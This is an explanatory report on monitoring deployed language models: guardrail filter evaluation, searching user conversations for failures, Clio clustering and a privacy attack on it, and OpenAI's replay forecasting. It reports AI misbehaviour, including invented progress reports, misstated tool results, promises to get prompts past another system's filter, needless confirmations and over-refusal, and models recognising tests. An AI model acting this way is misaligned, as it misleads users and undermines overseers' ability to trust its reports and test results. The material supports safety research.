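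The gambling set has 357 harmful and 399 benign cases. Sangfor's published rates imply that the original filter caught 152 harmful cases, missed 205 and wrongly flagged 71 benign ones, for an F1 score of 52.4%. After the gambling round, the filter caught 353, missed 4 and wrongly flagged 6, which raised its F1 score to 98.6%.

The table compares the original filter with the one produced in the sixth round. The last column shows the score a filter would get by flagging everything, calculated from the size of each set.

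| Test set | Harmful cases | Benign cases | F1 before | F1 after six rounds | F1 if everything is flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First disguise | 1,039 | 898 | 72.7 | 96.2 | 69.8 |
| False territorial claims | 2,034 | 1,795 | 21.6 | 99.1 | 69.4 |
| Dangerous safety advice | 128 | 56 | 61.0 | 99.2 | 82.1 |
| Help with gambling | 357 | 399 | 52.4 | 98.2 | 64.2 |
| Second disguise | 1,260 | 643 | 84.1 | 97.9 | 79.7 |
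| Third disguise | 413 | 497 | 58.0 | 97.0 | 62.4 |
| Published attack, first disguise | 500 | 0 | 74.8 | 94.0 | 100 |
| Published attack, second disguise | 529 | 0 | 82.2 | 97.1 | 100 |
| Published attack, third disguise | 500 | 0 | 71.5 | 92.4 | 100 |

The improvement is large on every set. Sangfor repeated the process with three other base models, of 2 to 8 billion parameters, and each scored above 93 on all nine sets, so the gains don't depend on one particular model.

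### How F1 can hide over-blocking

The original filter wrongly flagged about 430 of the 643 benign cases in the second disguise. It still had an F1 score of 84.1 because most cases in the set were harmful and it caught nearly all of them. The round for that disguise reduced the false positives to about 11, while missed harmful cases fell only from 33 to 29. Almost all of the improvement therefore came from blocking fewer benign requests, which the F1 score alone would not show.

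Sets with no benign cases cannot reveal over-blocking. The filter has nothing to flag wrongly, so its precision is always 100%, and the formula reduces to 2r / (1 + r), where r is recall. The resulting score is higher than recall, which makes the filter look better than it is. The updated filter's 92.4 on the third published attack corresponds to a recall of 86%, so it missed 71 of the 500 cases. On the other two published attacks it caught about 89% and 94%. These are good results on attacks from outside the company's traffic, but a filter that blocked every request would have scored 100 on all three.

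*Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) tested ten filters. The most accurate overall, Alibaba's Qwen3Guard-8B, judged 91.0% of prompts from public datasets correctly but only 33.8% of 145 new ones. That gap far exceeds the smaller set's margin of error of about 8 points, and it supports Sangfor's argument that fixed filters have trouble with unfamiliar attacks. But the new set has a similar imbalance, with 135 harmful prompts out of 145, so a filter that refused everything would have scored 93% on it.

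Setting separate limits for the two kinds of error is safer. *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2025), from the State Administration for Market Regulation and the Standardization Administration of China, does this for public AI services. Under its test method, a developer keeps at least 500 questions that the model should refuse and at least 500 that it should answer. The model must refuse at least 95% of the questions sampled from the first group and no more than 5% of those sampled from the second.

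Sangfor's rule for releasing an update has no separate limit for false positives. After the second disguise's own round, the filter wrongly flagged 1.7% of that disguise's benign cases. If recall stayed the same, the rule would have let that rate rise to about 22% before the F1 score fell by five points. This doesn't appear to have happened, since the F1 score was still 97.9 after the sixth round. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (2026) recommends running stored benign prompts through the new model after an update and measuring the false-positive rate again. This requires no new labels, and Sangfor already has the prompts.

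The updates did not noticeably harm the filter's general performance. Its scores on six public benchmarks stayed about the same or rose slightly. One of these, XSTest, tests for over-blocking with harmless prompts that contain alarming words, and *A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails* (2026) gives the example of "killing" a computer process. Sangfor's filter improved from 79.7 to 82.7 on XSTest, but seven of the nine other filters compared scored higher. This is also an F1 score, so some of the filter's remaining errors may be misses. The *Dual-Hypothesis* paper also reports its own filter's false-positive rate on XSTest, 4.8%, which makes its result much easier to interpret.

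### How close the benign cases are

A benign case tests the boundary only if it closely resembles a harmful one, as in Sangfor's pair on dangerous safety advice. Both texts give instructions for handling a gas leak in the same confident tone, but one recommends switching on an exhaust fan, which could ignite the gas. A filter has to assess the advice itself to separate them.

The gambling pair is easier. The harmful text is a question about which betting system is more scientific for a dice game, and the benign one is about how banks can use data to prevent illegal transfers. Both concern money, but only the first concerns gambling, so a filter could separate them by topic. A benign article about why betting systems fail would be a harder test.

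*Safety for Whom?* (2026) keeps the topic fixed more strictly. Both prompts in a pair name the same event or institution, but the benign one is a request for an explanation and the harmful one is a request to argue for a position. Training on these pairs sharply reduced wrongful refusals near the boundary, while the model still refused most of the harmful requests. Checking the generated pairs did not significantly improve the results further. Sangfor spends about three hours of each round checking and rebalancing its examples. It tested whether the rebalancing helped but did not test the label check, which may contribute less than its place in the process suggests.

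Even when the pairs are well matched, rare threats leave too few examples to measure the false-positive rate precisely. Sangfor found few cases of dangerous safety advice, so that set has only 56 benign examples. The updated filter's score of 99.2 implies two mistakes in the whole set, at least one of them a false positive. Even if the filter made no mistakes on the 56 benign examples, its true false-positive rate could still be about 5%.

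### Mistakes that nobody notices

Sangfor's process can correct only the errors that its monitoring finds, and training the filter on one threat did little to prepare it for others. The filter's score on the third disguise rose from 58.0 to 68.7 over the first five rounds, then to 97.0 in the round devoted to that disguise. In the fifth round, training improved the filter's scores on every threat it had already learned but lowered its score on the third disguise by 4.5 points. An unnoticed threat would probably have remained a weakness through all six updates.

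The monitoring method therefore matters a great deal. AdaptiveGuard, another self-updating filter in the comparison, learns when an input looks unusual, so it never reacted to the false territorial claims or the dangerous safety advice, which are written as ordinary sentences. Finding harms that nobody has built a filter for requires a broader search of users' conversations. Sangfor's system handles only single requests and single exchanges, so it can miss harm that develops over a longer conversation.

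Wrongly blocked requests are less likely to become tests. Every round in the period began with harmful traffic that the filter had let through, and benign cases were added as counterparts to that threat. If the filter wrongly blocked a harmless subject that no attacker was exploiting, nothing in this process would obviously start a round to correct it.

Unnoticed errors also make it hard to measure a filter in use. *Persona Guardrail* (2026) reports that another production filter wrongly blocks fewer than 1% of interactions and wrongly allows fewer than 2%. The second figure is trustworthy only if somebody also examined interactions that had raised no alarm, ideally a representative sample.

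### Whose idea of harm

Sangfor's blue team defines each threat, confirms the real examples and writes some of the benign test cases. As with Reflection AI's probe, the same judgement shapes both the training and the test data, so a high score mainly shows that the filter matches Sangfor's judgement. The company also sells the filter and chose which six of the 15 threats to present.

This matters most for the false territorial claims, which make up about 40% of the cases in the six production sets. In one of the harmful examples, a user assumes that the Chinese city of Chongqing belongs to South Korea and asks whether its hot pot now uses Korean chilli paste. Sangfor counts this as harmful because its categories follow the content rules of the country where it operates, though many developers would treat it as a factual error to correct. The company helped draft the standard from the State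 Administration for Market Regulation and Standardization Administration of China, which lists harming the national image and undermining national unity among its risks.

Foreign filters did badly on this set. Google's smaller ShieldGemma model caught none of the 2,034 harmful cases, and Meta's Llama Guard 3 scored below 1. Sangfor calls such results blind spots and attributes part of the gap to language. Another likely reason is that Google and Meta never meant their filters to block these statements. In *TRACE* (2026), which compares 18 filters under a different definition of harm, the ShieldGemma models instead blocked large amounts of safe content.

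The comparison is fairer for the disguised requests, because they include harms that most developers would want to block, such as fraud and making explosives. Because Sangfor published all nine sets, other researchers can relabel the disputed cases, add benign ones to the three sets that lack them, and calculate the two error rates separately.

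## Searching user conversations for anomalies: unhappy users and unusual clusters

Sangfor's staff can write tests for a new threat only once they know about it, and a classifier trained on known harms is poor at detecting new ones. Anomaly monitoring instead looks for anything unusual, such as an unfamiliar topic, the same request from many accounts, or a user who is growing upset. The developer then investigates whether any harm is involved.

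Sangfor itself looks for unfamiliar topics. According to *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (2026), the company's paper on its guardrail, the monitoring system scores how much each conversation differs in meaning from the filter's training data. It keeps those that score higher than 99% of the training examples. Even if customers' requests had not changed, about 10,000 in every million would pass this threshold. The system therefore groups the unusual conversations and sends a group to the blue team only if it contains at least 30 conversations. The team decides whether the group is a new kind of harm, a harmless change in what customers ask about, or noise.

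Judging conversations is harder without a specific problem to look for. In *Unknown Unknowns*, Srivastav, Pape and Schönherr (2026) tested this on 4,000 exchanges, half of which contained one of ten kinds of covert manipulation, such as hidden advertising or false claims of expertise. When they told GPT-4.1 which kind to look for, it missed 12% of the manipulative replies and wrongly flagged 10% of the others. When they asked only whether a reply was manipulative in any way, it missed 20% and wrongly flagged 19%. If 1% of replies were manipulative, about 8% of those GPT-4.1 flagged would be manipulative when it was told which kind to look for, and about 4% when it wasn't. OpenAI's o3 missed more than half of the manipulative replies when it wasn't told which kind to look for. The manipulation in this test was deliberately obvious, so real cases would probably be harder to find.

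### How OpenAI searches for unhappy users

OpenAI uses the user's mood to decide where to look. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes how the company searched past ChatGPT conversations in several languages, all from users whose settings let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. Sheahan gives the sample size only as "millions of conversations."

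A reasoning model looks for conversations in which the user becomes more frustrated, upset or discouraged. It then checks whether ChatGPT did something wrong that could have caused the change. If so, it explains the fault, quotes the evidence and describes the apparent effect on the user. Models then group the findings by theme. OpenAI does not use mood as a training target here, which is sensible because a model rewarded for keeping users cheerful could learn to flatter them.

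Sheahan gives seven examples.

| What ChatGPT did | How the user reacted |
|---|---|
| Described the wrong earthquake from outdated sources, then insisted it was right | Questioned the answer several times |
| Promised to work in the background and invented progress reports | Grew frustrated after waiting for hours |
| Wrote a spreadsheet macro that deleted entire rows, although the request was ambiguous | Reported that all the data had gone |
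| Asked the same follow-up question in eight replies in a row instead of doing the next step | Asked it to stop |
| Guaranteed that its prompts would get past another system's content filter | Grew frustrated when they failed |
| Gave step-by-step advice to a user who wanted to make a girl cry | Became anxious about whether she would reply |
| Polished a message asking someone for a gift card, after earlier advising against asking for money | Asked for rewrites of increasingly intense pleas for money |

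Most of these are everyday failures of honesty or care, which an attacker looking for dangerous answers would have little reason to provoke. Several would also be hard to spot in a single reply. A single offer of further help is harmless, and the macro looked acceptable until the user ran it. The gift-card message, which could have been part of a romance scam, was found partly by luck, because the model treated the pleading in it as a sign that the user was distressed.

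The themes also differed between versions of ChatGPT. GPT-5's faults more often concerned its tone, which was less casual than GPT-4o's, but it made fewer untrue statements. GPT-5.1 followed instructions better and was more accurate. These differences matched public complaints and OpenAI's own tests, which OpenAI treats as a check on the method. This shows that the search can detect differences people have already noticed, which is easier than finding faults nobody knows about.

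OpenAI tested the judging models by comparing their judgments with those of human experts on a mixture of production traffic and red-teaming conversations. GPT-5 was better than o3 at detecting faults and rating their severity from 0 to 7, and o3 was better than the older o1 at both. The test set had a higher share of faulty conversations than ordinary traffic, so the models' precision would be lower on ordinary traffic.

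### What "twice as likely" means

Conversations in which the user's mood worsened were roughly twice as likely to contain violations of the Model Spec, OpenAI's published rules for how its models should behave. Sheahan does not report the underlying rates, which could be, for example, 40% and 20% or 0.2% and 0.1%.

Suppose that mood worsens in 5% of a million conversations, and that 2% of those contain a violation, compared with 1% of the rest.

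| | Violation | No violation | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mood worsened | 1,000 | 49,000 | 50,000 |
| Mood did not worsen | 9,500 | 940,500 | 950,000 |
| Total | 10,500 | 989,500 | 1,000,000 |

In this example, 98% of the conversations selected by mood contain no violation, and about 90% of the violations are in conversations that the search never selects. In general, if d is the share of conversations in which mood worsens and k is the ratio between the two violation rates:

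share of violations selected = kd / (kd + 1 − d)

The share of violations that the search selects does not depend on how common violations are. If violations were twice as common in conversations where the user's mood worsened as in other conversations, the search could select half of all violations only if mood worsened in a third of conversations.

The selection also saves only modest effort, since a reviewer would find 20 violations in 1,000 selected conversations, compared with about 10 in 1,000 random ones. OpenAI's 2022 method for choosing samples to label improved the yield about twelvefold, though it targeted harms the company had already defined. Asking the model whether ChatGPT caused the change should remove many of the 49,000 benign conversations, but Sheahan does not say how many remain.

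The ratio also doesn't show that violations upset users. A long conversation gives ChatGPT more chances to break a rule and the user more chances to lose patience. If the models that identified violations also read the users' complaints, the complaints may have made them more likely to flag violations.

Users can also become unhappy when the assistant behaves well. In August 2026 Anthropic published early results from outside researchers who each studied about 250,000 conversations with Claude. A team at Oxford found that users tended to push back when Claude refused or disagreed. A team at Stanford found that friction was common but often productive, because it led people to clarify what they wanted.

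### Contented users can be misled

A search for unhappy users will probably miss people who are pleased with a harmful answer. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) searched 1.5 million Claude.ai conversations from one week in December 2025 for exchanges that could leave users with false beliefs, or lead them to hand over moral judgements or personal decisions to Claude. The most common severe problem was a risk of false beliefs, such as when Claude confirmed a user's delusions. It appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300.

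The researchers also examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated. Conversations with a moderate or severe risk of any of the three problems received a thumbs-up more often than average, as did those in which users seemed to have actually adopted false beliefs. Ratings were well below average when users had acted on Claude's advice against their own values, often because the users regretted it. A search for unhappy users would probably find many of those with regrets and miss many of those with false beliefs. The ratings come only from people who chose to give them, but the result is a good reason not to treat satisfaction as evidence of safety.

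Like user reports, a search for unhappy users tends to miss people who wanted a dangerous answer and got one, so a developer still needs classifiers for serious harms it can define in advance.

### How Clio finds patterns across conversations

Anthropic's Clio groups similar conversations by using a small model to answer set questions about each one, such as what the user wants. It then turns each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that places similar meanings close together, and uses the k-means algorithm to sort the answers into clusters. Analysts choose the number of clusters, which can be in the thousands.

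A larger model reads a sample of the answers in each cluster, writes a title and summary, and arranges the clusters into broader categories. Analysts explore the results on a map, which they can colour by language or by how often Claude refused, for example.

Clio has four privacy checks. Clio prompts its models to leave private details out of both the answers and the cluster summaries. It also drops clusters with too few conversations or accounts, and another model removes any summary that still contains private information. In a test on 5,000 conversations, an automated auditor found private information in about 10% of the conversations, 1.5% of the answers and none of the cluster summaries.

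To measure accuracy, Anthropic generated 19,476 conversations on known topics and checked whether Clio could recover the topics. Clio put 94% of the conversations in the correct category out of 20, compared with 5% for random guessing. Accuracy fell to 84% on a second set about harmful subjects, the kind of conversation that matters most for safety. Anthropic attributes part of the drop to Claude's reluctance to deal with such material, which also made the synthetic conversations worse.

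*Clio* estimates that analysing 100,000 conversations would cost $48.81, including $45 for reading and summarising them, assuming 1,000 tokens per conversation. A person spending five minutes on each would need more than 8,000 hours. At the same prices, analysing 100,000 agent sessions of 19,000 tokens, a typical length in Reflection AI's test set, would cost about $500.

Clusters can reveal conduct that looks innocent in any one conversation. Besides the coordinated accounts described earlier, Anthropic found accounts reselling access to Claude. Before the 2024 US elections, the company used Claude to pick out conversations about politics and voting, then ran Clio on them, and staff looked more closely at the suspicious clusters. Most of the election-related activity they removed was general campaigning, which Anthropic's rules forbid.

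But Clio needs many similar conversations to form a cluster, so it cannot find a single example of extreme misuse. OpenAI's models judge conversations one at a time, so they could find such an example, but only if the user became unhappy.

### Checking one detector against another

Clio also helps Anthropic find errors in its safety classifiers. Claude scores each conversation from 1 to 5 for how concerning it seems, and analysts compare the average score in each cluster with the share the classifiers flagged. A cluster with a high score and few flags may contain concerning conversations that the classifiers missed, while one with a low score and many flags may contain false positives.

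This showed that the classifiers often missed translations of sexually explicit material and flagged only 31% of a cluster about unrestricted role-play on sensitive themes. Besides the false alarms about résumés and Dungeons & Dragons described earlier, they flagged too many harmless requests for help choosing profile pictures.

In this comparison, Anthropic treated Claude's score as correct, so the apparent errors are disagreements between automated judges. A human ranking of 200 conversations by harmfulness correlated with Claude's at 0.84, which gives the score some support. But if Claude and the classifiers both miss a kind of harm, comparing them will not reveal it.

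Anthropic can turn a cluster into new examples without copying anyone's conversation. To reduce unnecessary refusals, it takes topics from Clio, then hires people to write examples about them and generates more with models, according to a company explanation quoted by the programmer Simon Willison.

Anthropic has since renamed the system Anthropic Insights and become more cautious about interpreting its results. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) warns that cluster descriptions tend to "assume the worst". The prompts favour titles that clearly describe harm, and a correct answer given without hedging may end up under "overconfidence". Claude will also find a problem in every conversation if the question asks it to.

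Two runs on the same data also produce different clusters. Anthropic therefore advises against using clusters to estimate how common a harm is. It adds that the accuracy figures from 2024 apply only to topics, because it had not tested how well the system judges users' emotions or a model's behaviour. The Oxford findings depend on both kinds of judgement, so they need the same caution.

Privacy makes these mistakes harder to catch, because researchers cannot read the conversations behind a cluster. Anthropic had its outside partners try their questions on WildChat, where they could check the answers. Some questions that worked there still gave misleading results on Claude conversations. Anthropic withheld all the answers to one of Oxford's questions because it suspected that bad wording had distorted them.

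### Reading everyone's conversations to find a few

The obvious objection to both methods is that they analyse the private conversations of people who have done nothing wrong. If 100 conversations in a million are harmful, searching them all means processing 9,999 harmless conversations for every harmful one.

Anthropic's main reply is that people do not read the conversations. Its help page promises users that, in this kind of analysis, employees see only broad patterns and have no access to raw conversations. *Clio* also argues that testing before release cannot anticipate every risk, and that human review on this scale would be impractical and could expose reviewers to distressing material. Anthropic does not act against accounts automatically on the basis of clusters, and it consulted civil-society groups and published the design partly to maintain users' trust.

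These protections are weaker when Anthropic looks for misuse. Safety runs omit the minimum cluster size and the final privacy check, and authorised staff can read flagged conversations. This is reasonable, because a rule that hides small groups of innocent users would also hide small groups of abusers. However, the published privacy results do not describe these runs, which can lead to a ban. Anthropic also passes aggregated evidence of violations from research runs to its safeguards team, so the research and safety uses overlap.

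Consent is another difficulty. OpenAI's search respected users' data settings, and Anthropic's outside study of its coding tool used data only from people who had opted in to sharing it. For Claude.ai conversations, *Clio* relies on Anthropic's privacy policy, which permits analysis of aggregated and anonymised use. A data setting gives users a clearer choice than a privacy policy does, but failures that mostly affect people who opt out will be harder to find. The people users write about, such as the girl in OpenAI's example, are not asked for consent under either arrangement.

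### Whether summaries can expose a person

A summary that names nobody may still identify someone through a combination of ordinary details. *CLIOPATRA* (Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz, 2026) tested this on a local copy of Clio by adding invented medical conversations, one at a time, to 1,000 real conversations from a public dataset. The attacker knew the target's age, gender and one symptom, could add conversations to the data, and could read the resulting summaries. When the system used Claude models, the attacker identified the illness of 39% of targets, compared with 22% for guessing from the known facts alone.

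Larger samples gave more protection. An attacker who knew five symptoms could learn the illness of 26% of targets from the summaries in a sample of 1,000 conversations, 8% in one of 10,000 and 2% in one of 100,000. Answers found this way were always correct, so even with the largest sample, the attacker would know which guesses to trust.

Across four families of models, Clio's automated privacy check approved all 163 summaries that had revealed an illness, often on the grounds that age, gender and symptoms were too general to identify anyone. Anthropic had earlier measured the check's accuracy at 98%, but on examples with more obvious private details, such as names and addresses.

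Annamalai and colleagues reported the problem to Anthropic, which acknowledged the risk and described measures it was considering. Before releasing its outside partners' data in 2026, Anthropic gave privacy specialists at Imperial College London two weeks to try to identify users from the clusters. The specialists identified nobody but linked one cluster to a popular open-source project. Anthropic now plans to require many more users per cluster.

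The audit does not settle the dispute, because it assumed an attacker who works only from published data. Anthropic considers planting conversations possible but far too difficult for the likely reward. It argues that an outsider would not know a study's dates or questions in advance, and that planted conversations would have to survive random sampling and human review. Annamalai and colleagues reply that the outside researchers or their acquaintances could know those details, and that a privacy audit should assume a stronger attacker than seems likely.

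Random sampling is probably Anthropic's best defence. If a study includes one conversation in 100, an attacker can compensate by planting 100 times as many conversations, but cannot raise the 1% chance that the target's conversation is included. This protects any particular person well, but an attacker who targets hundreds of people would still have a good chance of finding some of them in the sample.

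*Urania* (2025) proposes a similar system with a formal guarantee called differential privacy. It adds random noise so that the results depend very little on any one conversation. For any two sets of conversations, D and D′, that differ by a single conversation, and any set of possible results S, the system M must satisfy:

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

Smaller values of ε and δ give stronger privacy. Annamalai and colleagues tested the system with ε at 25, which lets the two probabilities differ by a factor of about 72 billion, so the formal guarantee offered almost no protection. Even so, the share of the attacker's confident answers that were correct fell from 100% to 48% with Claude models. The privacy protection also makes the results less useful, including by reducing their coverage of topics.

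A strict differential privacy guarantee would also defeat part of the purpose of anomaly monitoring, because results that must be nearly the same with or without any one conversation cannot reveal a single dangerous one. Differential privacy is therefore better suited to published research than to searching for individual misuse.

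## Replaying ordinary conversations: OpenAI's Deployment Simulation

Searching production traffic reveals a failure only after users have experienced it. OpenAI also uses this traffic before release, to forecast how often a new model will misbehave. In a method called Deployment Simulation, the unreleased model answers conversations that people had with an older model. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues tested the method on several versions of GPT-5 in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. OpenAI's shorter account, *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (June 2026), presents it as a complement to red teaming.

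### How a replay becomes a forecast

OpenAI picks user messages at random from recent traffic. For each one, it keeps the conversation through that message, deletes the rest, and has the new model write the next reply, which the user never sees. For example, if a user asked GPT-5.2 for a cake recipe and then asked it to convert the quantities to ounces, OpenAI would keep the conversation through the second request, discard GPT-5.2's answer, and have GPT-5.4 do the conversion.

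An automated audit then searches the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour OpenAI has not seen before. OpenAI adds any that matter to its list, writes instructions for grading each behaviour and finalises the wording. The share of replies the grader flags is the forecast. After release, OpenAI runs the same grader on the model's real conversations to check the forecast, and also checks whether the list left out anything important.

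Each replay stops after one reply, so it can't show how the user would have reacted to the new model or whether the conversation would have gone wrong later. In preliminary experiments, simulating several turns did not noticeably improve the estimates.

Williams and colleagues tracked 20 behaviours. Eleven are kinds of disallowed content, such as harassment or unsafe advice about self-harm. The other nine are mostly forms of dishonesty, such as inventing search results. GPT-5 graded both the replays and the real replies, so comparing them cannot reveal mistakes that GPT-5 makes consistently. Reflection AI's tests had the same weakness.

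OpenAI does not publish what Deployment Simulation costs. Most of the human effort goes into building the system once, and wider coverage then mainly requires more computing. If each of 20 behaviours needs its own grading pass, 200,000 replays require 4 million gradings.

### Which conversations OpenAI used

The study covers about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. Roughly 200,000 came from each of GPT-5 Thinking, GPT-5.1 Thinking and GPT-5.2 Thinking, and 700,000 came from GPT-5.4 Thinking. The "Thinking" versions reason before they answer. OpenAI respected users' data settings, as it did in its search for unhappy users, and automatically removed identifying details, but the same privacy objections apply.

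OpenAI left out Temporary Chats, its own employees' conversations and those of business customers on ChatGPT Enterprise. It also left out its coding agent Codex and requests that arrived through other companies' software. It excluded conversations with attached files because the system could not process them.

The forecasts therefore apply to a filtered part of OpenAI's traffic, which probably under-represents people who plan serious misuse and avoid sharing their data.

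### Ordinary prompts and hard ones

For launch decisions, OpenAI also uses Challenging Prompts, a set of real conversations selected because earlier models had handled them badly. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5 produced disallowed harassment in 17.8% of its replies to Challenging Prompts, more than 300 times the rate of about 0.056% in replays.

As with OpenAI's difficult mental-health conversations, the higher figure does not represent ordinary use. The hard prompts are useful because they produce many more failures to study, about 178 in every 1,000 replies compared with about one in every 1,800 ordinary replies.

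Hard prompts are a poor guide to how often a problem occurs, and even to whether it is becoming more common. OpenAI chose them because older models failed on them, and a new model may fail on different prompts. If the new model stops failing on them altogether, the test can no longer detect further improvement.

### Did replay predict what changed?

Williams and colleagues compared replay with Challenging Prompts on nine kinds of disallowed content across three model updates. In 13 cases, the real rate rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5. Replay predicted the direction correctly in 12 of these cases and Challenging Prompts in seven.

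Much of the gap comes from extremism. All the models had perfect scores on the extremism prompts, so Challenging Prompts predicted no change in any of the three updates, and the researchers counted each of these predictions as wrong. This is a real weakness in a test that has become too easy for the models. Without extremism, replay was right in nine of ten cases and Challenging Prompts in seven. When smaller changes are included as well, the two methods were almost level, with replay right in 17 of 24 cases and Challenging Prompts in 16.

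A developer also cannot know before release which rates will change by a factor of 1.5, so it can only judge how far to trust a forecast of a large change. The published figures imply that replay forecast 12 changes of at least that size and got the direction right in 10, while Challenging Prompts showed 17 and got 13 right. Replay is still more accurate by this measure, but by much less than the headline comparison suggests.

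### How close the rates were

Replay also forecasts how often a behaviour will occur. Across the three updates, its typical error was a factor of 1.5, so for a behaviour that occurred 10 times in 100,000 replies, it might have forecast 15 or about 7. The table gives some of the results for GPT-5.4, per 100,000 replies.

| Behaviour | Real rate with GPT-5.2 | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | Real rate with GPT-5.4 |
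|---|---|---|---|
| Misstating or inventing tool results | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Stating facts it had reason to think false | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

In calculator hacking, the model uses its web browser to do a calculation but behaves as if it had searched for the answer. GPT-5.4 might do this with the cake recipe. Replay predicted a large fall in this behaviour, but the rate tripled, to about 21 times the predicted rate.

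The simplest alternative to replay is to forecast that nothing will change. Replay was more accurate than this forecast for 11 of the 20 behaviours but was no better overall. If the two methods were equally good, replay would compare at least this well about 66% of the time (p = 0.66).

Replay beat the no-change forecast for eight of the 11 behaviours whose rates changed by at least 1.5-fold, but for only three of the other nine. The grouping partly explains this difference, because the no-change forecast is by definition wrong by at least 1.5-fold in the first group and by less than that in the second.

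The overall result also depends on how the researchers scored the forecasts. If the grader flagged K of N real replies and the forecast rate was p, then:

loss = −[K log p + (N − K) log(1 − p)] / N

A forecast has a low loss if it gave the real outcome a high probability. Common behaviours affect the loss most. The forecast for false facts was wrong by a factor of only 2.5, but it added more to the loss than the 21-fold error on calculator hacking. Replay had a higher total loss than the no-change forecast, but would have had a lower one without false facts. Without tool results, where replay did well, the gap would have been about 2.5 times as large. Twenty behaviours are too few to show which method is better, because one or two of them can reverse the result.

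Challenging Prompts were worse than replay at forecasting rates for six of nine behaviours (p = 0.047). But OpenAI didn't design these prompts to forecast rates. The researchers derived the forecasts by fitting a line for each behaviour to results from only three earlier models, which makes them a weak baseline.

The researchers registered their first GPT-5.4 forecasts on March 6, 2026, before the model's release. They improved the system and filed their final forecasts on April 20, after the release but a day before they looked at the outcomes. After seeing the outcomes, they corrected two errors that had favoured replay, and they do not treat the win over Challenging Prompts as confirmed. They published the results from every stage, which makes the weaker final figures easier to trust.

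### Where the errors came from

A forecast can fail because the replay differs from the real product or because users start asking for different things. Williams and colleagues separated these causes by having GPT-5.4 replay its own conversations after release. Since the model and the requests were the same, any difference from the real rate had to come from the replay system or from chance. If A is the rate when GPT-5.4 answers GPT-5.2's old conversations, B is the rate when it answers its own, and R is its real rate:

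A / R = (A / B) × (B / R)

The first factor on the right measures the change in conversations, and the second measures how realistic the replay is. The largest errors came mostly from poor realism. With a perfect replay system, the worst forecast would have been wrong by a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. The researchers suspect the main cause was a difference between the replay software and the software that runs ChatGPT. OpenAI has since fixed this difference.

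Using more recent conversations might reduce the remaining error. The rate of a behaviour often varied more from week to week under one model than between models, though updates to ChatGPT's instructions may explain some of this.

By July, the system had improved. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports that when GPT-5.5 replayed its own conversations, the typical error was a factor of 1.2. This measures only how realistic the replay was, so the error of a real forecast could be larger. OpenAI also acknowledged that it could not fairly check its earlier forecasts for GPT-5.5 because the system had changed too much. Much of a forecast's appeal is that people can check it later, and a developer that keeps changing its method loses this advantage unless it also keeps the old version running.

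For GPT-5.6, OpenAI forecast that disallowed sexual content would rise from about 0.05% of replies to 0.07% and that harmful mental-health replies would fall from 0.03% to 0.02%. It judged that the rise did not materially change the model's risk, and released the model. OpenAI's statistical test allowed a 10% chance of a false finding for each behaviour, with no correction for testing several at once, so one of the two changes could easily be noise.

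### A failure that nobody had listed

Replay can also reveal misbehaviour that a developer did not think to test for. Calculator hacking first appeared with GPT-5.1. Williams and colleagues later ran their audit on a simulated release of that model and found the behaviour, so OpenAI could have learned of it in advance. The replayed conversations came from an older model that did not behave this way, but the ordinary requests in them were enough to elicit the behaviour from the new one.

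The audit of GPT-5.4's real conversations found nothing new, so the researchers conclude that no new kind of misbehaviour occurred in more than about 0.003% of replies. That assumes the audit notices every new behaviour that appears at least ten times in 700,000 conversations. The single past success, which involved a fairly common behaviour, is weak evidence for this assumption.

### Whether the model can tell it is being tested

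A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would with real users. Researchers call this recognition evaluation awareness. *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026) reports that it has already influenced the results of alignment tests. Replays should be less affected because they use real conversations.

Williams and colleagues measured it in three ways, using replies from GPT-5.2. They gave the complete conversation to a separate copy of the model and asked whether it came from real use or a test. They also searched the model's private reasoning for statements that it was in an alignment test, and for thoughts about how somebody might grade or monitor it.

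| Source of the conversation | Labelled a test | Reasoning mentions an alignment test | Reasoning about grading or monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real traffic | 5.4% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Replays | 5.1% | 0.007% | 0.08% |
| Tests for scheming | 99.99% | 26.8% | 61.9% |
| Tests for cheating on tasks | 100% | 1.2% | 76.0% |
| SWE-Bench, a coding test | 100% | 0% | 29.1% |

In each traditional test, the detector labelled between 98.9% and 100% of the conversations as tests. It relied mostly on obvious signs, such as exam-style questions. When it mistook real traffic for a test, the user was often trying out the model's abilities or asking for help with schoolwork.

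These results strongly favour replay over invented scenarios. They are weaker evidence that replay is better than Challenging Prompts, which also come from real conversations but were not included in the comparison. The results also don't establish that a model can't distinguish a replay from real use. The detector had to judge whether each conversation was a test, and it could give the same answer for replays and real conversations even if it could distinguish them when asked to.

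### Replaying the work of coding agents

OpenAI did run such a side-by-side comparison for coding agents, whose sessions are much harder to replay than a chat. An agent may call tools hundreds of times, and each result depends on files and websites that have since changed. Giving an unreleased model access to the live systems would risk causing the damage the test is meant to predict.

Williams and colleagues therefore had another model simulate the tools, as Reflection AI did for some of its sessions. They used about 120,000 sessions from OpenAI employees. The simulating model could consult the original session, a copy of the code as it stood at the time, a database of past tool responses and a read-only connection to network services. A judge then compared a real continuation with a simulated one and had to pick the real one. It mistakenly picked the simulated one 49.5% of the time, close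 to the 50% expected from guessing. When the simulator had none of these resources, the judge made that mistake 11.6% of the time.

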